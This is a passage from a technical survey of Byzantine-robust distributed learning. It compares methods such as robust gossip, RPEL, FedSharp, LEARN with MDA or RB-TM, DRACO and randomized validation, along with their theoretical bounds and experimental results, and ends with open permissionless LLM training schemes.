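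Nobody can check these conditions in advance, because $\mu_2$ depends on which nodes are honest. A network that can tolerate attackers spread evenly across it may not tolerate the same number placed next to its few long-distance links. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack, Spectral Heterogeneity, that finds the weakest division of the graph and pushes the two sides apart, much like the attacker in the first example. In a test on handwritten digits with $\mu_2 = 16$, it disrupted ClippedGossip and a rule like MoNNA's more than dissensus or the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, but CS₊ was highly resilient. Both the analysis and the test again require nodes to work synchronously.

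### Choosing new neighbours every round

A fixed sparse graph gives attackers a permanent weak point. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) avoids this with RPEL, a method in which each node chooses $s$ new peers at random in every round. The node trains locally, requests its peers' models, and combines them with its own using a robust rule, which in the experiments is nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Nodes request models because attackers could otherwise send theirs to every honest node in every round.

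The number of attackers among a node's $s$ chosen peers varies by chance, so El Mrini and colleagues choose $s$ large enough that honest models are very likely to remain a majority for every node throughout training. For a fixed share of attackers, $s$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, $n$. With 100 nodes and $s=15$, a round takes 1,500 model transfers, compared with 9,900 if every node exchanges models with every other.

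With ten attackers among those 100 nodes, a node should expect at most seven attackers among its 15 peers in any of 200 rounds. RPEL still reached very high accuracy on handwritten digits against sign flipping and the two attacks from 2019. On CIFAR-10, with three attackers among 20 nodes, accuracy was close to 75% with six peers per round and no better with all 19. RPEL also did better than methods on fixed random graphs for the same number of messages, especially when the graphs were sparse.

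El Mrini and colleagues simulated peer selection among 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, and report that 30 peers per node preserve an honest majority for 200 rounds. They did not train models at this scale. By direct calculation, the chance that at least one honest node gets a Byzantine majority during those rounds is about 6%. Over 2,000 rounds, the number they used for CIFAR-10, it rises to almost 50%. A Byzantine majority at one node in one round need not ruin training, but the convergence proof does not cover that case.

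The proof also requires $\kappa + 1/\hat h < 1/6$, where $\kappa$ is the robust rule's coefficient and $\hat h$ is the smallest number of honest models a node combines. Since $\kappa$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$, fewer than one in eight of the combined models may come from attackers, which is a stricter condition than an honest majority. The experiment with 100 nodes allowed seven in 16. For the 100,000 nodes, the formula that guarantees a small enough share of attackers with 95% confidence gives $s = 635$ rather than 30, which is still far fewer than all the nodes.

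RPEL reduces the number of messages per round, but all nodes must share a clock and be able to reach one another, so it does not help sensors that can only contact nearby devices. It also assumes that nodes can choose uniformly from a reliable list of participants.

Attackers can also target the choice of peers. *LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) studies Elevator, a protocol in which nodes find well-connected hubs by exchanging lists of addresses. In simulations, malicious nodes making up 2% of the network took over every hub by recommending one another. The paper's defense lets the hubs form and then replaces them with randomly drawn nodes, and it withstood up to 10% attackers. Each node computes the draw from the identifiers of the old hubs, so attackers that control those hubs might still influence the result.

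*Granite* (2025) protects peer selection and uses robust averaging. Nodes remember the identifiers they have seen, which makes it harder for attackers to keep appearing as new peers. They also adjust their filtering to the estimated share of attackers. The paper reports convergence with up to 30% Byzantine nodes on changing graphs up to nine times sparser than existing theory requires.

### Identifying attackers and cutting their links

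A rule that only limits attackers leaves them some influence throughout training. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to identify the attackers instead.

1. The nodes train for a while with an existing robust method, so that the honest ones hold similar models.
2. Each node divides a reserved part of its data into two halves, computes a gradient on each, and sends both to its neighbours.
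3. Each node scores its neighbours and stops listening to those with scores above a threshold.
4. The nodes continue with ordinary gossip training over the remaining links. A correction compensates for links that now carry models in only one direction.

Two gradients from a neighbour are more informative than one. Their deviations tend to point the same way if the neighbour's data come from a different distribution, but are independent noise if it has the same kind of data as everyone else. The method also controls the expected share of honest nodes among those it rejects.

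Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error then shrinks to zero at a rate of order $1/\sqrt{hK}$ after $K$ steps, the same as without attackers. They assume that all honest nodes draw their examples from the same distribution, so the result is consistent with the lower bounds for uneven data. Under this assumption, a clinic with unusual patients would look like an attacker. The lasting error in He and colleagues' result is also zero when all honest nodes have the same loss, so the gain concerns the smaller differences between nodes that come from finite samples.

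The theory also treats attackers as nodes whose data come from another distribution. This does not cover an attacker that sends normal gradients during the test and false models afterwards, and the published procedure tests the neighbours only once. The nodes must go through the three stages together: initial training, detection and further training.

### Honest models that arrive with errors

Wireless connections can distort models even if everyone is honest. Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *FedSharp*, show that these errors accumulate as models pass from node to node. If each node averages $q$ received models, the variance of the accumulated noise settles near

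$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2q\eta c},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of one transmission, $\eta$ the step size and $c$ the curvature of the loss. Smaller steps increase the noise because training corrects it more slowly. In their experiments, the step size fell to a sixteenth of its initial value over 500 rounds, so the noise variance would rise about sixteenfold.

Noise can also make an attacker's model look better than an honest one. In the hidden attack, attackers send the average of the honest models with a large change to one parameter. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the result often has a lower loss than any honest model. A node that picks the model with the lowest loss on its own data will therefore often choose the attacker's.

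Each FedSharp node first compares every model it receives with the coordinate-wise median and discards those whose difference from the median is concentrated in very few parameters. It then averages the 33 remaining models with the lowest loss on its own data. During local training, the node keeps its model close to that average and favours parameter values at which small errors do little harm.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine. When the Byzantine nodes sent random models, FedSharp reached 94.8% accuracy on handwritten digits if data was similar across nodes and 93.5% if it was uneven. Basil, an earlier method that picks a single model by its loss, reached 29.4% and 35.0%. Most of this gap comes from noise, since Basil did about as badly without attackers. Each Basil node also received only ten models, compared with 66 for each FedSharp node.

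Results on CIFAR-10 were much lower, with FedSharp reaching between 32.8% and 48.8% depending on the attack and the data. Under the hidden attack with uneven data, it reached 33.0%, against 31.6% for a version of Basil that shares some of the raw data. Sinha and colleagues caution that a single run cannot establish so small a difference. They drew the uneven data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5, which is milder than the 0.1 used in several tests described earlier, and they say strongly uneven data remains an unsolved problem.

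The attacks were also fairly simple. The first filter checks for changes concentrated in a few parameters. Its formula implies that, without noise, an attacker could pass it by spreading the change equally over about 630 of the digit model's roughly 90,000 parameters. The attacker's model would still need a low enough loss to be among the 33 chosen.

In the network that Sinha and colleagues call a ring, each node sends its model to the next 66 nodes instead of only the next one. This ensures that at least 33 of the 66 models a node receives are honest, wherever the attackers are. The nodes take turns in a fixed order, so a slow node delays every node after it.

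## Can one method withstand attackers, delay and unequal data together?

Almost all the defences in the last section need nodes to run synchronously. Throttle and weighted aggregation accept updates whenever they arrive, but both need a trusted server, and neither Throttle's tests nor the proof for weighted aggregation covers clients with different data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues addressed all these difficulties together in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. Their $n$ nodes have no server, hold different data and train models whose loss need not be convex. Up to $f$ nodes are Byzantine, and messages may take any finite time to arrive. Every node must be able to reach every other, so the method does not suit sparse networks.

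### Agreeing on an average

Nodes that train without a server have to bring their vectors together without moving far from the honest average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this task averaging agreement. Suppose that honest node $j$ starts with the vector $x_j$ and ends with $y_j$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two honest nodes' vectors. A deterministic algorithm achieves $C$-averaging agreement if, for every whole number $N$,

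$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N} \quad\text{and}\quad \|\bar y - \bar x\| \le C\,\Delta(x).$$

Raising $N$ brings the nodes arbitrarily close together, while their average never moves by more than $C$ times the original spread. If four honest nodes hold 0, 4, 8 and 12, their average is 6 and their spread is 12. With $N = 10$ and $C = 0.1$, they end within 0.012 of one another, and their new average lies between 4.8 and 7.2.

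Consensus is a stricter task, in which all honest nodes must output exactly the same vector. No deterministic protocol can guarantee it in an asynchronous system if even one node may fail, because the others cannot distinguish a stopped node from a slow one. Consensus becomes possible under stronger assumptions about delays, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it too demanding for models with billions of parameters.

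Training does not need exact agreement, because a smooth loss has similar gradients at nearby models. If $L$ bounds the curvature of the loss, its gradients at two models a distance $r$ apart differ by at most $Lr$. With $L = 10$ and models 0.001 apart, the gradients differ by at most 0.01.

An older task, approximate agreement, allows small differences between outputs but usually requires the convex validity described earlier. In an asynchronous system, meeting that requirement takes more than $(d+2)f$ nodes, even more than with a server. Averaging agreement drops convex validity and limits only how far the average can move.

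Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, found that a similar relaxation helps when there is a server. They first required the output to lie in the smallest ball containing all honest vectors, but meeting this condition can still require more clients as the number of parameters grows. If the condition allows a radius up to $\sqrt2$ times as large, an honest majority is enough.

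### From averaging to learning, and back

El-Mhamdi and colleagues turn any algorithm for averaging agreement into a training method called LEARN. All nodes start from the same random parameters, and iteration $t$ goes as follows.

1. Each node computes a gradient on a batch of its own data.
2. The nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients with $N = \lceil \log_2 t \rceil$, which divides the largest distance between gradients by at least $t$.
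3. Each node takes a training step with its resulting gradient.
4. The nodes run averaging agreement on their models with $N = 1$, which at least halves the largest distance between models.

The last step is needed because two nodes' updates at iteration $t$ may still differ by an amount proportional to $1/t$, and these differences can add up without limit, as the sum $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ does. Halving the distance between models at every iteration prevents them from drifting apart, and the expected squared distance falls at least as fast as $1/t^2$.

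As before, $K$ is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same model. LEARN guarantees that the honest models end within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of one another, and that the average honest loss has a gradient no longer than

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,C\,K$$

at their average. (Both limits apply to root mean squares.) The constant $C$ carries over because attackers can shift the average gradient by at most $C$ times the honest spread. Once the models nearly coincide and the batches are large, that spread is about $K$. As long as the true gradient is longer than $CK$, the shifted step still points downhill.

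The reduction also works in reverse. Suppose nodes must average the vectors $x_j$ and already have a learning method with constant $C$. Node $j$ can use the loss $\|w - x_j\|^2/2$, whose gradient is $w - x_j$. Any two nodes' gradients then differ by the distance between their vectors, so $K$ equals the spread of the vectors. The average gradient is $w - \bar x$, so reducing its norm to at most $CK$ brings the nodes within $CK$ of the honest average. Learning and averaging agreement are therefore equally hard, apart from an arbitrarily small increase in $C$, and any limit on averaging also applies to every training method.

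LEARN's guarantee requires $K$ to be finite over all possible parameters, which rules out the earlier regression example with gradients $w$ and 0. Batches must also grow during training, because noise hides attacks more easily as the true gradient shrinks. The proof needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ iterations and batches of up to order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 1,000 times as many iterations, with batches up to 100 times as large.

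If all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, $K$ is zero. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that nodes can then skip the agreement on gradients and still make the final gradient arbitrarily small.

### What delay costs

As in the first section's ten-node example, a node can safely wait for at most $h$ messages, counting its own. With 101 nodes and five attackers, the largest quorum is therefore $q = h = 96$, which may include five messages from attackers and leave out five from honest nodes.

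Suppose that 86 honest nodes hold 0 and ten hold 1. Five attackers behave like honest nodes that hold 0, and messages from five of the ten nodes with a 1 arrive late. Each of the 86 nodes then receives 91 zeros and five ones. It would receive the same messages if every honest node held 0 and the attackers sent the five ones. In that case the honest spread would be zero, and averaging agreement would require the node to output 0. Because the node cannot distinguish the two cases, it must output 0 in both, and the remaining honest nodes have to end close to it. But the honest average in the first case is 10/96, so no algorithm can have a $C$ below about 0.104.

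In general, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no asynchronous algorithm can do better than

$$C = \frac{h+2f-q}{h},$$

which is $2f/h$ when $q = h$. Waiting for fewer messages makes the limit worse. With a quorum of 90 instead of 96, it rises from 0.104 to 0.167.

If every message arrived on time, the 86 nodes would receive all ten ones, which is more than five attackers could have sent. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves, with a two-case argument like the earlier one, that the limit for synchronous systems is $f/h$, or 0.052 here. Unbounded delay doubles this limit even with a trusted server, so the increase comes from delay rather than decentralisation. Delay also doubles the size of the honest minority that may lose all influence, from five nodes to ten.

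No asynchronous method works if a third or more of the nodes are Byzantine. A network of three nodes shows why. Node A holds 0, node B holds 1, and the third, an attacker, reports 0 to A and 1 to B. Messages between A and B are delayed. A cannot wait for B, because B might be an attacker that never replies. In that case every honest node would hold 0, so A must output 0. By the same reasoning B must output 1, so the two disagree. Replacing each node with a group of $f$ nodes extends the argument to $n = 3f$.

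A method that tolerates any delay can still train slowly. If the five attackers stay silent, each of the 101 nodes has to wait for all 96 honest messages, so if one honest node takes an hour each round, every round lasts an hour. If the attackers answer promptly, the five slowest honest nodes may be left out of every round.

A server can avoid the wait by applying each update on arrival, but *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (2022) explains that some error is then unavoidable when nodes hold different data and delays are arbitrary, even without attackers. By contrast, the limit for averaging agreement is zero without attackers ($f = 0$), because nodes can safely wait for everyone.

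### Minimum-diameter averaging

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms for averaging agreement. In one, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), each node collects $q$ vectors and picks the subset of $q-f$ vectors with the smallest diameter. A subset's diameter is the largest distance between any two of its vectors. The node averages the vectors it picked, exchanges the result with the other nodes, and repeats.

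The case $q = h$ shows why this brings nodes together. A node could always pick $h-f$ honest vectors, so the set it does pick has a diameter of at most $\Delta$. If attackers are rare enough, the sets of two honest nodes share at least one honest vector.

- Each set may contain $f$ vectors from attackers. These lie within $\Delta$ of the shared honest vector, so an attacker's vector in one set is at most $2\Delta$ from one in the other.
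- Because of delays, up to $2f$ honest vectors in one set may be missing from the other. These differ by at most $\Delta$ from the honest vectors that take their place.

The two averages therefore differ by at most

$$\frac{2f + 2f}{h-f}\,\Delta = \frac{4f}{h-f}\,\Delta.$$

This is less than $\Delta$ if $h > 5f$, which means $n \ge 6f+1$. With 101 nodes and five attackers, each exchange reduces the largest distance to at most 22% of its previous value.

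Each exchange can also shift the honest average. In the same example, the first shift is at most $0.16\Delta$, and the limit on each later shift is 22% of the one before. Adding them up gives

$$C = \frac{f(3h-2f)}{h(h-5f)},$$

or about 0.20. When attackers are very rare, this approaches $3f/h$, which is 1.5 times the lower bound.

MDA fails at $n = 6f$. Suppose five honest nodes hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the sixth node is Byzantine. Each node at −1 does not receive one of the two 1s and receives −1.9 from the attacker. It must then drop one value from −1.9, −1, −1, 0 and 1. Dropping −1.9 leaves a diameter of 2, while dropping the 1 leaves a diameter of 1.9, so the node keeps the attacker's value and moves only to −0.975. The attacker sends 1.9 to the nodes at 1, which likewise move to 0.975. The largest distance between honest nodes therefore shrinks only from 2 to 1.95. Sending values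 closer to −2 and 2 would slow agreement even more.

Searching for the best set also takes a lot of computation. With 101 nodes and five attackers, there are about 61 million ways to leave out five of 96 vectors, and this number grows exponentially with the number of nodes if the share of attackers stays the same. In a faster variant, each node drops the $f$ vectors furthest from its own. This variant needs $n \ge 7f+1$ and has about the same constant when attackers are rare. MoNNA later combined a similar shortcut with momentum.

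### Reliable broadcast with a trimmed mean

The attacker among the six nodes succeeded by sending different values to different nodes. Reliable broadcast prevents this by having nodes pass on the messages they receive and accept a message only after enough others have confirmed it. Two honest nodes therefore cannot accept different vectors from the same attacker in the same exchange. An additional procedure, the witness mechanism, ensures that any two honest nodes have at least $n-f$ accepted vectors in common.

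In the algorithm RB-TM, each node then takes a trimmed mean, removing the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values. After trimming, any two honest nodes have at least $n-3f$ values in common. This number is positive if $n \ge 3f+1$, so RB-TM tolerates as many attackers as any asynchronous method can.

For each parameter separately, RB-TM keeps the honest average within $2f/h$ times the original honest range. With a single parameter, this equals the lower bound. With many parameters, the errors combine, and the combined honest ranges can be up to $2\sqrt h$ times as large as $\Delta$. The general guarantee is therefore much weaker:

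$$C = \frac{4f}{\sqrt h}.$$

### How good are the guarantees?

The table gives the constants for models with many parameters and five attackers, with $q = h$.

| Nodes | Lower bound for any method | MDA | RB-TM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.63 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 31 | 0.38 | 13 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.91 | no guarantee | 6.0 |

These numbers multiply the largest distance $\Delta$ between honest vectors in averaging, and the largest difference $K$ between gradients in learning. Suppose honest nodes have the losses $(w-a)^2/2$ with minima $a$ spread from 0 to 10, so that $K = 10$. With 101 nodes, no asynchronous method can guarantee a final distance from the best $w$ below about 1.04, and MDA guarantees a distance of at most about 2.04.

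A constant above 1 is a weak guarantee, because every honest node's vector already lies within $\Delta$ of the honest average. If nodes knew one other node to be honest, they could copy its vector and do better. For large models, RB-TM's constant is below 1 only if $h > 16f^2$, so five attackers require more than 400 honest nodes. RB-TM's guarantee gets worse as the network grows, even if the share of attackers stays the same. With 1,010 nodes and 50 attackers, its constant is 6.5, while MDA's stays at 0.20. RB-TM may do much better in practice than this worst case.

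With 31 nodes, MDA is near its limit, and each exchange is guaranteed to reduce the largest distance by only about 5%. The shifts of the average therefore keep adding up, and agreement takes much longer. At iteration 1,000, LEARN needs $N = 10$ for the gradients, which takes nine exchanges with 101 nodes but 146 with 31. *Asynchronous Fully-Decentralized SGD in the Cluster-Based Model* (2022), which covers crashed nodes but not Byzantine ones, points out that El-Mhamdi and colleagues' analysis does not count these extra rounds.

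RB-TM's tolerance of almost one third also depends on $K$ being finite. If differences between honest gradients grow with the average gradient, the earlier limit of $1/(2+B^2)$ still applies, which is below one third when $B$ exceeds 1.

Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, use a different standard, comparing an algorithm's error with the best a node can guarantee. A node that cannot identify the attackers has to treat the average of any $n-f$ vectors as a possible honest average. Its best choice is the centre of the smallest ball containing all these candidates. In asynchronous systems, MDA's distance from the true honest average is at most 10.4 times that ball's radius. Their own box algorithm tolerates almost one third attackers and avoids MDA's exponential search, but its bound is of order $4\sqrt d$ times the radius,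 or 4,000 times for a million parameters. They list the requirement for asynchronous MDA as $n > 7f$, although the original proof needs only $n > 6f$.

### What the experiments measured

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested how much their methods slow training, using image classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They set $f = 1$, so nodes allowed for one attacker, but they report no experiment in which a node attacked. In a run with seven nodes, the fewest that MDA permits for $f = 1$, training on CIFAR-10 progressed much as it did with plain averaging.

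The speed tests used ten nodes. On large networks, MDA was at most 1.7 times slower than plain averaging with the simpler procedure for similar data. The paper describes the slowdown with the full procedure for non-IID data as "almost the triple", which could mean either nearly three times slower than plain averaging or nearly three times the 1.7 slowdown, about five times slower. RB-TM added slightly more than a tenfold overhead, and its slowdown was twice as large with the non-IID procedure as with the simpler one. Small networks slowed down much more than large ones because plain averaging had left most of the connection unused and the extra rounds congested it.

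The experiments also used easier conditions than the theory allows for. Each experiment ran on machines from a single cluster with fast connections, and the reported speed was that of the fastest node. The paper describes no artificial delays. Batches had a fixed size of 100, although the proof needs them to grow. The experiments therefore support the claim that the method can run with tolerable overhead on large models, but they provide no evidence about its accuracy under attack or severe delay.

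Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, tested MDA under attack, but in synchronous rounds. Ten nodes trained a digit recogniser, and one of them reversed the sign of its gradients. The data were only mildly uneven, with eight nodes each holding 10% of every digit's images, one holding 5% and one holding 15%. MDA exceeded 91% accuracy with a server but failed to converge without one.

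Without a server, replacing the mean in MDA with a geometric median raised accuracy to 77.8%, and a box algorithm based on the geometric median reached 78.8%. With two attackers, the modified MDA reached 65% but was unstable, and the box algorithm reached 62%. Both the mean-based and the median-based methods failed when each node held at most two of the ten digits.

This does not contradict the theorem for LEARN, because in the procedure Cambus and colleagues describe, nodes agreed on gradients but never on models. They found that after 100 rounds some nodes' models had learned well and others had not. LEARN's last step should prevent this kind of drift, but whether it would have made MDA succeed here remains untested.

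### Later methods

Few later papers attempt the whole combination. *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) reuses MDA for reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error. Gaucher and colleagues extend their robust gossip to asynchronous networks in an appendix. Their nodes proceed without waiting for up to $b$ neighbours, which doubles the constant in the robustness condition. For CS₊, the condition tightens from $4b < \mu_2$ to $8b < \mu_2$, so a complete network of 100 nodes tolerates 11 attackers instead of 19. Unlike LEARN, this version works on sparse graphs, but the result covers only averaging, not a full training run.

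ByzSGD, an earlier method from El-Mhamdi's group, replaces the single trusted server with several copies. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, it tolerates up to a third of the servers and a third of the clients being Byzantine in an asynchronous system, but it does not cover non-IID data. *Partially Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) handles very different data by letting clients keep some parameters to themselves. It has one variant for late updates and another for Byzantine clients, but none for both. *Asynchronous Decentralized SGD under Non-Convexity* (Zhou and Pu, 2025) requires no server and no limit on how much clients' data differ, but it assumes bounded delays and no attackers.

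No method in the table has a "yes" in every column, where "yes" means that the method's proof or its tests cover the condition. SecureAFL comes closest in experiments, since its tests combined attackers, late updates and uneven data, but it needs a server and its proof assumes a limit on delays.

| Method | No server | Unbounded delay | Non-IID data | Non-convex loss | Tested under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
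| LEARN with MDA or RB-TM (El-Mhamdi and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes, if $K$ is finite | yes | no |
| ClippedGossip | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| FedSharp (Sinha and colleagues) | yes | no | yes, but weaker if strongly uneven | yes | yes |
| Asynchronous decentralized SGD (Zhou and Pu) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| BASGD | no | no | in the proof only | yes | yes |
| Weighted aggregation (Dahan and Levy) | no | no | no | in tests only | yes |
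| Throttle (Otsuka and colleagues) | no | yes, if every client eventually reports | not tested | yes | yes |
| Zeno++ | no | yes | depends on the trusted data | yes | yes |
| SecureAFL | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

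## Can contributions be checked instead of filtered?

The filters described so far can reject honest updates computed on unusual data and let careful attacks through. The alternative is to check whether the client did its assigned work. If that work is to compute the gradient of a known model on a known batch, there is one right answer, which anyone with the same model and batch can also compute.

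### Computing every gradient several times

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) has several clients compute the same gradient, and the server takes a majority vote. The simpler of its two versions tolerates $f$ attackers.

1. The server divides the clients into groups of $2f+1$ and gives each group its own part of the batch.
2. Every client in a group computes the gradient on that part.
3. For each group, the server accepts the vector that most members sent.
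4. It adds up the accepted vectors and takes a training step.

Even if all $f$ attackers are in the same group, the $f+1$ honest members outvote them. The server therefore recovers exactly the gradient it would have had without attackers, and training produces the same model. The attackers may also change from round to round, which the proof for client momentum does not allow.

No method can guarantee exact recovery with fewer than $2f+1$ copies of each gradient. If only $2f$ clients compute a gradient, $f$ attackers can agree on a false vector and split the vote evenly. With 45 clients and five attackers, each gradient needs 11 copies, so the clients together do only as much useful work as about four clients would without duplication. Recruiting more clients barely helps if the share of attackers stays the same. With 1,000 clients, 100 of them attackers, the group does the useful work of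 about five.

Chen and colleagues measured how much checking slowed the training of a large image classifier with 45 clients, five of them malicious. Computation per step rose from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds. Including communication and the server's work, a step took about 68 seconds, compared with 30 for plain averaging and 254 for the geometric median. The server needed 212 seconds to find the median, so a robust rule that needs less computation would probably have been faster than both checking and the geometric median.

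The vote also requires honest copies to match exactly. Different processors can round the same calculation differently, so a group with mixed hardware might not produce a majority.

### Checking a random sample and banning cheats

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) describes a method that needs no server and recomputes only a few gradients per step. All peers can access the training data, and each peer's random seed is public, so everyone knows which batch it should have used.

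1. Each peer computes its gradient, splits it into one part per peer, and broadcasts a hash of each part. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it commits the peer to what it computed.
2. Each peer collects one part from everybody, combines the copies with centred clipping, and sends out the result.
3. The peers jointly generate a random number that attackers can neither predict nor influence. It picks some peers as validators and others as their targets.
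4. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own. If the hashes differ, it accuses the target.
5. All peers repeat the disputed calculation. They ban the target if it cheated and the accuser if it did not.

A peer could also cheat when it combines the parts in step 2. To detect this, the peers draw a random direction, and each broadcasts one number, the component of its clipped difference from the result along that direction. These numbers must add up to zero. Each peer communicates an amount of data of order $d+n^2$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ peers, so the checks add very little communication for a large model.

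If a client faces a check with probability $p$ in each round, the chance of catching it within $k$ rounds of cheating is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Chance of a check per round | Caught within 10 rounds | Caught within 100 rounds | Rounds for a 95% chance | Average number of bad updates until caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 | 100 |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 59 | 20 |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | 29 | 10 |

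Only rounds in which the client cheats count, so an attacker gains nothing by spacing out its attacks. This differs from filtering, where a small bias can add up over thousands of rounds. For non-convex losses, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that reducing the gradient's length to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps that includes, apart from constants,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^4} + \frac{n^2\delta\sigma^2}{m\varepsilon^2},$$

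where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\delta$ the initial Byzantine share and $m$ the number of checks per step. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the noise term by 16 but the attackers' term only by four, so attackers hardly matter when the target is precise enough. The peers still need clipping, because a single unlimited update could ruin the model before anyone checks it.

In the main test, seven of 16 peers were Byzantine, and Byzantine validators never accused anyone. With one validator per step, the chance that an honest validator checks a particular attacker in a given step is $\frac{9}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{15}$, or 3.75%. An attacker that cheats in every step then has a 99.7% chance of being caught within 150 steps. This fits the CIFAR-10 result, where the peers had usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps of the first attack. With strong clipping and one validator, training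 recovered from every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*. Recovering from that attack required two validators per step, or one eighth of the computing power.

Gorbunov and colleagues also trained a language model on 16 machines, again with seven attackers. Training recovered from every attack they tried, but they left out the two attacks from 2019, which would have required extra communication between the attackers.

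The protocol has trouble with stragglers. It treats a missed deadline as a violation, and any peer may remove a violator but is removed along with it. If attackers use this rule against honest peers, they lose one member for each honest peer they remove, so seven attackers among 16 peers become six among 14. But if an honest peer removes an honest straggler, the network loses two honest peers.

A ban also achieves little if the attacker can return under a new name. A heuristic defense against such Sybil identities requires newcomers to compute correct gradients for many steps before their contributions count.

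### Correct work on bad data

Both methods require the checker to have the client's data. That is easy when strangers train a language model on public text, but a clinic cannot let other participants recompute its gradients without showing them its patients' records. Recomputation therefore suits open training of large models much better than training on private data, which is what McMahan and colleagues designed federated learning for.

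A correct computation is also no evidence that the data are good. In Gorbunov and colleagues' tests, label flipping counts as cheating because everyone has the right labels. But in the earlier backdoor attack, a client with private photographs of Southwest planes could label them as trucks and then follow the training procedure exactly. Even a cryptographic proof that the client followed the procedure would not reveal the false labels. Shared data reduce this problem but don't remove it, because someone may have poisoned a public text collection before training began.

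If the data are shared, a validator that has kept the old model could in principle check whether a late update is honest by recomputing its gradient. This check is as exact as it would be for a fresh gradient, so the update's age and distance no longer matter. Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol does not use this check because its peers work synchronously.

### Synchronising rarely

Sending a full gradient at every step takes too long over home or office internet connections, so many recent runs build on DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2023). As in FedAvg, contributors take many local steps between messages. They then average the changes in their models and use the average like a gradient to update the shared model.

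*Covenant-72B* used a compressed version of this scheme. Contributors trained for 20 minutes, or 30 local steps, then communicated for about 70 seconds, so their processors were busy 94.5% of the time. They sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, at two bits each plus the positions, and saved the rest for later rounds. INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run with vetted participants, synchronised every 100 steps. Each of its rounds took about 38 minutes of computing and 8.3 minutes of communication, according to *Covenant-72B*.

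Recomputing a contribution takes more compute when rounds are long. A validator with the same hardware as a *Covenant-72B* contributor would need about 20 minutes to recompute one contribution.

Synchronising less often helps with slow connections, but a slow computer can still delay the others at the end of a round. *Covenant-72B* avoided this by fixing the length of the computing period. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central program waits for only $K$ of $M$ groups of machines and leaves the others out of that update. This protects against hardware failures but, like the quorums discussed earlier, can raise the attackers' share of the updates.

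In other variants, nodes keep computing while messages travel. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) describes Eager-Async DiLoCo, in which each contributor combines its own latest change with the average from the previous round. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) splits synchronisation into a partial averaging step that runs during training and a stricter one that all nodes wait for. The paper reports that brief communication failures disrupt training less, because nodes do not have to abort and restart the exchange.

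*Agora* divides its model into seven parts, each held by several nodes. Coordinating programs send each batch through one node per part, give faster nodes more work, and skip nodes that have failed. Nodes holding the same part average a small fraction of their parameters in the background. In tests with models of about a billion parameters, training tolerated up to tenfold differences between machines. It got worse when fewer than about 85% of nodes took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system removed the failing nodes. During the public run, nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63% as many tokens (pieces of text) per unit of computing power as a conventional run in a data centre.

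### How open runs choose contributors

INTELLECT-1 accepted only contributors on an approved list. Runs that anyone may join need another way to keep bad work out.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that scores the usefulness of each update and pays contributors in cryptocurrency. Gauntlet does not require contributors to follow an exact procedure, because a contributor may find a better one, for instance by processing more data.

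1. It checks many contributors for late or malformed updates. It also compares a few of their parameters with its own, to see whether they trained from the current model.
2. For a small random sample of contributors, it measures how much the update lowers the loss on random training data:
$$\ell(w) - \ell(w-\beta\Delta),$$
where $\Delta$ is the update and $\beta$ a small step size. It turns the results into a ranking that carries over from round to round.
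3. It repeats the measurement on data assigned to that contributor. Someone who trained on the assigned data should usually improve the model more there than on random data.
4. It multiplies the contributor's ranking by a running average of the results from step 3. The highest-scoring contributors get equal weight in the update, and the others get none.

Step 3 is meant to catch people who copy another contributor's update or register twice and upload the same work. A copied update does better on the copier's assigned data than on other data only about half the time, so the copier's running average, which counts successes as +1 and failures as −1, stays near zero. But the test uses only the sign of the difference, so a copier might pass by adding a little training on their assigned data to someone else's update.

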